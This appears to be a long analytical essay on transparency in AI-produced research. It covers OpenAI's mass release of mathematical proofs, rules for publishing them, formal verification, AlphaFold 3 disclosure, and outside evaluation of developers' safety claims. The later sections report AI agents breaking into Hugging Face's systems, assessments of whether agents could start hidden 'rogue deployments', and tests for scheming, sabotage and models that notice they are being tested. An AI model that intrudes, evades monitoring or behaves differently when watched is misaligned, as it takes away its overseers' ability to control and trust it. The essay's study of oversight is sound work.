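These rules assume that a paper has a human author who understands it. By September, that was often untrue. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, and the model soon solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 Fields Medal winners published a letter of protest about a week after news of the solution.

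In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao posted on 11 September (Tao, 2026), the medallists argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solved problem is only a proxy for it. When a person solves a famous problem, others spend years simplifying the argument until a student can learn it from a textbook. Companies were rushing to announce solutions without proper write-ups or citations, and leaving that work to others. The medallists feared that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground".

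A week later, when the letter had over 7,000 signatures, Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) printed a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen pointed out that mathematicians already accept results that no single person can absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. But each part of the classification had an author who could answer questions about it.

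On 21 September, OpenAI announced in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not publish the solutions. It had approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board. The *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* published by the resulting group, AGMAI, explains that they preferred to set up an independent group of nine, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that members receive no money, that nobody from a company takes part in their conversations, and that only confidentiality limits what they can say. Hairer had signed the medallists' letter, while another member, Timothy Gowers, had publicly declined to.

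The group published its rules on 29 September. A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts.

### The advisory group's rules

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The rest advises companies that do so anyway, drawing on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper and takes responsibility for it, the existing customs of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks are enough. If nobody understands it yet, the company should do the following.

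1. *Search the literature.* Cite the papers that first introduced the ideas in the proof, even if the model came up with them independently.
2. *Rewrite the proof* as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction, precise theorems and standard terms.
3. *Deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls.* The repository should give each paper a permanent identifier and record every later change. A place for readers' comments would help.
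4. *Disclose how the result came about.* This means the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the chain of thought, the time taken and an estimate of the cost.
5. *Formalise the proof as far as possible*, which means translating it into a language such as Lean so that a program can check it. If this would take too long, state how much is done.
6. *Report the failures.* Explain how the model came to work on each problem. For a large batch, also say how the company chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty defeated the model.
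7. *Pay for people to understand the results*, through existing non-profit funders, so that the company doesn't decide who studies what.

The first two steps mostly shift work from readers to the company. If a company publishes a proof with missing citations and invented terminology, hundreds of readers each have to work out what is new. The company can have a model do much of that work once. The group expects models to do this less well than a good human author would, but doesn't accept that as a reason not to try.

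In the fourth step, the group compromises by asking only for summarised reasoning, since companies have their own reasons for withholding the raw text. A summary is enough for checking a proof, because the argument is in the paper. It is much less useful for settling a complaint about credit, because the raw text might show the model recalling a particular paper that the summary leaves out. Chinese researchers have proposed tiered access to reasoning, which would suit this case well. Everyone could read the summary, and someone investigating a complaint could read the raw text.

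### How the October release measured up

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release, said the company had drawn on the group's rules. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release over the following days. The 722 papers concerned 372 problems, of which OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

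| What the group asked for | What OpenAI provided on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Citations and readable papers | Papers, with a promise of better citations and exposition in future |
| An independent repository | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revisions |
| Model and prompts | An unnamed internal model, and prompts for ten results |
| Summarised reasoning | Summaries for the same ten |
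| Time and cost | Estimates, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Formal proofs | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Failures | About 4,000 problems posed |
| Money for understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI had only a week to adapt, and 42% is a lot of formal proof by any earlier standard. The missing prompts are harder to excuse. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, publishing the other prompts would mostly have meant copying a few hundred pieces of text.

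Averages are also least informative about the most important result. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The proof implies that the usual estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). OpenAI noted that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not show how much work it required.

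By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics, as Leech and colleagues note. The repository's public history makes the changes easy to follow.

Reactions were divided. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes excitement at the discoveries and fear for peer review and graduate study. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the release in a statement the next day. It called the simultaneous release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", not of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

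AHM's best point is that OpenAI used the advisory group to lend the release legitimacy while ignoring the group's opening request, that it not run these tests. OpenAI answered that request only indirectly, by arguing that it has to test its internal models on mathematics to build tools for scientists and that it was working to release the model responsibly. The need to build such tools is a fair reason to run the tests, but it doesn't explain why the company should run them on thousands of open problems before anyone else has the model. AHM also denied that the release advanced mathematics, which goes too far, since a follow-up paper building on the zeta-function theorem appeared within four days.

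### Why the number of failures matters

The list of solutions covers 372 of the 4,000 problems posed, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the total. A reader who saw only the list might think that the model solves nearly everything. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model became worse, because a success rate depends on which problems the company chooses, so the group wants to know how OpenAI chose them.

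Counting the failures also raises the time and money spent per result. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, three hours, then 4,000 attempts take 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. On the same assumption, including the failures would make it $1,000 to $11,000. A university deciding whether to buy such a service needs the larger figures.

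Failures matter for reliability too, at least where there is no formal proof. Some failed attempts produce a wrong proof that looks right. Let *N* be the number of problems posed, *S* the number of solutions announced and *e* the share of failed attempts whose wrong proofs get past the company's checks. The number of wrong solutions on the list is then

*W* = *e*(*N* − *S*)/(1 − *e*).

If *e* were 1%, a list of 372 solutions would contain about 37 wrong ones if it came from 4,000 problems, but only about four if it came from 800. A reader who knows roughly how often the checks fail still can't tell which is the case without knowing *N*. There were only three withdrawals in the first days, so the real *e* was probably well below 1%, and complete formal proofs bring it close to zero for the problems they cover.

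Selective reporting is a familiar problem in drug trials, where companies used to publish the successful trials and not the others. Mathematicians have seldom had to worry about it. A human mathematician's abandoned attempts don't make the finished proof less likely to be right, because the author and the referees understand the proof. Abandoned attempts matter more when a machine makes thousands of attempts and people read only those that pass a filter.

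### What a formal proof settles

In Lean, the author writes the theorem in a precise language and then supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and anyone can run it on an ordinary computer. A reader can therefore be sure that the theorem is true without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about its model, which is possible with very little else that a secretive company publishes.

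What the reader does have to check is the statement. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A formal version could read:

*For every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime.*

Suppose that the author forgets the words "greater than *n*". The statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. The proof is valid, but it doesn't prove the intended theorem. Alper and colleagues warned of this in June, when they wrote that the difficulty of formalisation lies in translating between a computer's version of a concept and a person's. This risk is also why the advisory group asks for a "challenge file", which contains the theorem without its proof. People can then study the statement by itself, and a separate program can confirm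 that the finished proof establishes exactly that statement.

Some statements are much harder to check than others. The statement of the zeta-function theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. A number theorist can read it quickly and doesn't need to read the 199 pages to be sure of the result.

Yang–Mills theory is at the other extreme. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the strong nuclear force, and in October OpenAI's model proved that one exists in the strict mathematical sense. The formal statement of this result has to spell out what counts as a Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger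 tests, and the proof passed them. They think a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard part is determining whether the theorem is the one announced.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, described below, came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, so the difference matters little in this case. But a company that calls a result "formally proved" should say precisely which theorem it means and list what else the proof relies on. The October release included a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so anyone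 relying on it has to check the status of all three.

Even when it proves the right statement, a formal proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. Lean's kernel would accept a proof built on someone else's unpublished idea as readily as an original one. When Tristan Buckmaster wondered whether his own sessions had contributed to an OpenAI solution, a Lean proof could not have settled the question. Douglas and colleagues also found an attribution problem in the Yang–Mills material, which did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction is based on.

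People may not learn much from it either. The medallists' letter is most persuasive on this point. Leech and colleagues could think of no practical use for the zeta-function theorem, and the main value of such a theorem is the understanding it gives. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a similar view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it, that subject experts guide the formal libraries, and that mathematicians build curated repositories and publish in more formats, including exposition. Universities would have to reward such work, because a young mathematician now gets far more credit for a new theorem than for explaining someone else's.

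### Raw data and expert shepherds

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that scientists still had to turn into understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study each result and advise on how to release it.

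This position has some merit because it is candid about what the manuscripts lack, and nobody at the company has to pose as the author of an argument they can't explain. It also leaves interpretation to people who know the subject. But researchers who publish raw data normally describe the instrument that produced it. Astronomers would not welcome images from an unnamed telescope with secret settings. OpenAI can reply that a proof, unlike an image, can be checked without the instrument, which is true as far as correctness goes.

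The shepherds gave different advice for different results, which created an accidental experiment. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI published its refutation immediately, releasing the paper and Lean proof together. Three complexity theorists, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, had agreed to help study the refutation. In the *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the experts whom OpenAI had informed explained their role and invited colleagues to take part. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Computational Complexity suggests starting with O'Donnell's.

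The Yang–Mills proof went to a committee of five chaired by the physicist David Gross, whose role KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced. The committee decided to check the material before letting anyone else see it. The advisory group objected immediately. It argued, in the passage theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October, that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it needed the delay to finish the Lean proof. Since OpenAI now said the proof was finished, the group saw "no scientific reason" to wait.

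A week later, the committee was still comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones, and Douglas and colleagues hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematics would take longer. On 25 November the committee gave in and published everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of.

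The committee still thinks a short, fixed hold is a good idea, and its findings are the best evidence for one. Without the check, people would have read a theorem that was slightly too weak and a paper that gave too little credit to earlier work. Preprint servers also hold papers for a few days while moderators look at them. But the committee conceded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and that physicists had not yet discussed what the policy should be.

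The advisory group seems to have had the stronger argument. Outsiders could have found the weak theorem and the missing credit in the published files, perhaps sooner, since they far outnumber the few people who had early access. Labeling the files "unassessed" warns readers about as well as delaying publication does. The delay also let a handful of people study a major result for a month while their colleagues could not, which seems to conflict with the purpose of sharing raw data. The case for delay would be stronger if the material were dangerous, but nobody claimed that about Yang–Mills theory.

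### AlphaFold 3, where there was no proof to check

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, such as DNA or drugs. Nobody can prove that a predicted shape is right, so a laboratory has to determine the real structure, which may take months, and compare the two.

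The paper's main claim was that AlphaFold 3 is more accurate than earlier methods across many kinds of molecule. To test this, other researchers need to run the model on cases they choose, preferably structures solved after its training data ended. The companies had published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but this time they supplied only pseudocode, an outline of the program written partly in ordinary language. They also offered a free web service with a daily limit. It accepted only a short list of small molecules, so chemists could not use it to predict how a new drug candidate would bind, which was one of the most interesting abilities in the paper.

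More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had waived its own rule that authors make their code available, and that referees had not been able to test the program properly. The editors answered that they wanted to keep publishing research from companies, a great deal of which never appears in a journal. This is a real dilemma, but a journal that waives the rule for the most famous laboratories has a hard time enforcing it on anyone else.

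DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academics could download the code for non-commercial use and apply for the weights. By then other groups were already rebuilding the model from its published description. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, with its training code and a licence that allows commercial use. Both groups reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's.

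The rebuilt models show that the pseudocode was detailed enough for skilled teams to work from. But if Boltz-1 had done badly on some class of molecules, its developers could not have told whether the method or their copy of it was at fault. Few biologists could have afforded to train a copy just to check a paper. The claim made for a prediction method therefore remains largely untested unless the model is disclosed, whereas disclosure matters mainly for credit and understanding when the result is a proof.

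### Recording what AI decided

AlphaFold 3 is a named system with its own paper, but AI more often affects a study through dozens of small choices that the published methods leave out. A December 2026 proposal in the journal *PLOS Biology* would address this with a record of the decisions that AI shaped.

Take a laboratory that tests whether a drug slows the growth of tumours in mice. A language model suggests leaving out two mice as outliers, measuring tumours by volume instead of weight, and using one statistical test over another. The usual disclosure would be a sentence saying that the researchers used a language model in their analysis, which tells a reader next to nothing. A useful record would have an entry for each choice:

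- what the researchers asked, and which version of which model they used
- what the model suggested, and what the alternatives were
- whether the researchers had already seen the results
- who accepted or rejected the suggestion, and why

A second team could then put the two mice back into the analysis and see whether the drug still appears to work. If the effect disappears, the finding depended on the suggestion to exclude them, and readers can judge whether the reason for it was good.

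Researchers will be most tempted to leave out the third item. Three choices with two options each give eight possible analyses. If the drug did nothing and the eight were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The real figure would be lower because the analyses share most of their data, but a model can run all eight in a minute and recommend one that looks significant. So the record has to include the analyses that the researchers dropped, for much the same reason that OpenAI's 372 solutions needed to be reported alongside the 4,000 attempts.

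Keeping such a record by hand would be tedious, and people would fill it in later from memory, making it unreliable. Software can save the prompts, outputs and times as the work goes on, but somebody has to write down at the time why a researcher agreed with a suggestion. It would be sensible to require this only for choices that could change the conclusion.

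## Letting outsiders check a developer's safety claims

Companies also publish research on the safety of their own models. This research warrants more scepticism than a mouse experiment because the company designs the tests, owns the model, writes up the results and loses money if the results are bad. Merton's organised scepticism works only if outsiders can examine the evidence, and their access depends on what the company agrees to.

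### What a system card can establish

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually describes the training in general terms and reports the results of tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how much it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer, and whether it deceives people or sabotages its work. It also describes the safeguards and explains why the developer thinks it can release the model.

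An outsider with an ordinary account can rerun the public benchmarks on the released version, try to get past the safeguards, and see whether the card's figures agree with each other. The rest requires trust:

- *Private tests.* If the company keeps the questions and scoring rules to itself, nobody else can tell whether the test was hard.
- *Unreleased versions.* Some results come from earlier checkpoints or from versions without safeguards, which customers never get.
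- *Undisclosed training.* If the company trained the model on examples much like the test, a good score reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere.

Even an honest test supports a narrower claim than readers may assume. Suppose a card reports that a model attempted sabotage in none of 300 simulated tasks. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no attempts would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 1%. A company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day could have nearly 1,000 attempts a day without contradicting its card. This estimate assumes the model behaves the same way in simulations as in real work, which is doubtful for a model that often remarks that someone is testing it, as GPT-6 Astra does.

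Many cards include results from outside testers, but on the company's terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and had to keep confidential anything they learned from a model that was still unreleased at the time of publication. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let several groups publish detailed reports. But readers can't tell whether it turned any others down.

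They may also overestimate what the testers saw. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, including comparisons with pre-release checkpoints. What such tests can reveal depends partly on whether the testers can read the model's chain of thought. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given several groups this access, but that it provided more than ordinary access only when a test required it.

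Outsiders can review a company's method without repeating the work. When OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, few outside groups had the equipment to do the same. OpenAI gave reviewers its procedure and results, and published which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

METR (2026) went further, reviewing the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see. It published an updated review alongside the original, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public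 report. This process resembles peer review at a journal, except that other researchers can't inspect the removed passages.

### Agents that come without safety results

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent AI agents. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about outside testing. The researchers considered 13 of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agents themselves for only four of those.

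Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private. Others build an agent on another company's model and can point to that model's system card. The card is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because the danger depends partly on what the agent can do. A model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page matters much more once the model has access to email and a bank account.

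### Evidence before audits

After the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, many people called for independent auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) replied that this was premature. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives only her own views.

Her argument starts from the auditor's job of comparing a company's conduct with a standard, such as accounting rules in a financial audit. Nobody has comparable rules for the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because researchers have no settled way to measure it. Companies' claims about this risk are also too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who passed a company would therefore mostly be reporting a private judgement.

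Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence however they can, and publishing as much of it as possible. She expects this to help in three ways. Companies would learn enough about each other's methods to copy and test them, which they rarely do privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the argument over standards. And readers could judge the investigators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

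METR's own practice falls somewhat short of this. Its report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but, as Cotra acknowledges, omitted the prompts and code. The missing prompts are a serious gap by the replication standards described earlier.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research instead asks evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. Apollo is now testing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is fairly definite because one clear counterexample would refute it. Another is that "strong evaluations" do not elicit subversion, which depends on what counts as strong. Cotra seems right that someone has to settle such questions in public before a verdict means much. But a company that has to defend a definite claim may produce evidence it would otherwise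 never have collected, so auditors needn't wait for finished standards.

### Total research transparency

The most radical proposal would make the research itself public. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI jointly. Cotra (2026) describes the plan's main mechanism in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code, network designs or experimental results, and can run any experiment that a researcher can run. If one party objects to what another is doing, they discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

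Cotra is enthusiastic because she has tried the alternative. For METR's risk report, described below, she and her colleagues had to send companies a questionnaire in which every question was obviously connected to misalignment. They could ask whether a model reasoned in internal numbers instead of English, but they could not ask for a detailed description of the training. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material, and when outsiders saw it, they raised many points that the group had missed.

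With open research, outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter. Enforcement would be simpler because competitors could see a violation and would have the expertise and motive to report it. Open research would also make it much harder for a company to train a secret loyalty into a system that governments rely on.

One serious objection is that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets. Cotra accepts that governments would have to force them to take part. Another is that America would give up much of its lead over China. The plan's rationale is that a lead matters less once both countries have agreed not to race. That is true only while the agreement lasts, and if it collapses, neither side can take back what it has shown the other.

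Total transparency could also make capabilities spread faster. *Plan A* keeps the weights secret, even from the researchers who run experiments on them, and protects customers' data. Keeping the weights secret would stop a thief from copying a finished model, but a government outside the agreement could still use the published methods to train its own if it had enough computing power. Bostrom's worry that openness intensifies a race applies here as well. *Plan A* argues that everyone would see a dangerous line of research early enough to ban it, but this assumes they could agree on a ban. So total transparency makes sense as part of a treaty, but much less sense for one company or country acting alone. Cotra expects the world to end up with a more limited system based on outside assessors.

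### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI is now trying such a system. Outside groups used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover.

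On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | Main task | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control, and check whether their reasoning would reveal it | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Use models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work proceeds |
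| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest trial-and-error training run, including cases its monitors missed | Details differ by assessment |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its staff six weeks from early December. The terms that the groups have published show how an assessment proceeds:

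1. *Agree on the scope.* METR can set its own priorities, for example, but only within the one training run and the agreed access.
2. *Choose the people.* OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.
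3. *Examine the material on site.* Transluce gets a few models, at least one of them internal, along with raw chains of thought, many transcripts, selected tests and safety documents. It can ask for more. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
4. *Talk to employees.* Apollo can hold substantive conversations with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI first.
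5. *Send OpenAI the draft.* OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
6. *Take disputes higher.* Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee if that fails.
7. *Publish the report*, with an account of the limits. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the committee will receive the unredacted findings.

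The fourth step has a further restriction. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team dropped a safety test because a model kept failing it. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is useful because an unexplained refusal looks bad, but readers still wouldn't learn about the dropped test.

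Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report is published. Security researchers also allow time for repairs, since announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is reasonable as long as it has a fixed end.

Goodfire has the most awkward conflict of interest. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work is closer to consulting than to an independent check, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

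This access falls far short of an employee's, as Transluce says in its own announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

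Still, the terms are better than those of 2025. Transluce has editorial control apart from the listed restrictions, while the earlier contracts let OpenAI veto a whole publication. The most valuable gain is probably the right to describe the restrictions, because an assessor who can't publish the evidence can then tell readers how much weight to give the conclusion.

### METR's report on four companies

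METR had already made a different arrangement with four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed AI agents that these companies were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

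METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report. METR is unusually frank about what it gave up in return. Any company could leave the pilot unannounced, so the public can't tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew. Companies could remove their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims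 that were neither solid nor especially relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

That last admission is the most troubling, and more access won't remove the problem. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would help, as would having several competing evaluators, so that no company could escape criticism by dropping one of them.

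The table compares who controls the evidence under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions? | Who sees the raw evidence? | Who may publish against the company's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company | The company, and sometimes outside testers | Anyone, but only what they can find from the released model |
| OpenAI's 2025 testing contracts | Testers, within an agreed area | Testers, as far as OpenAI allows | Nobody bound by the contract |
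| OpenAI's embedded pilots | Assessors, within a scope that OpenAI accepts | Approved assessors, for selected material | Apollo and Transluce, except for protected information |
| METR's risk report | METR, if it could justify each question | A small METR team, for what the companies supplied | METR, except for non-public facts that a company withheld |
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Everyone, except for weights and private data | Anyone |

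### What the law requires

All the real arrangements in the table depend on a company's consent. Legislators have begun to require some disclosure, though mostly of plans and summaries.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially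 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also send the office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The code sets a deadline of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm.

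Much of this information never reaches the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe and justify the redactions. Large developers also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In Europe, developers send full model reports to the regulator, and the code asks them to publish a summary only where needed.

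A published framework can also be weak. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in July and gave none of them better than a C+. Five of the companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of these lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. California and New York don't require an independent audit. The European code calls for outside evaluation in many cases, but the company normally picks the evaluator.

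The laws' sponsors, from New York, Illinois and California, want more than the laws require. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for slowing development, with independent verification by third parties, and added that the framework should not replace government action. For now, a scientist who doubts a published safety result has no right under the Californian, New York or European rules to see the data behind it.
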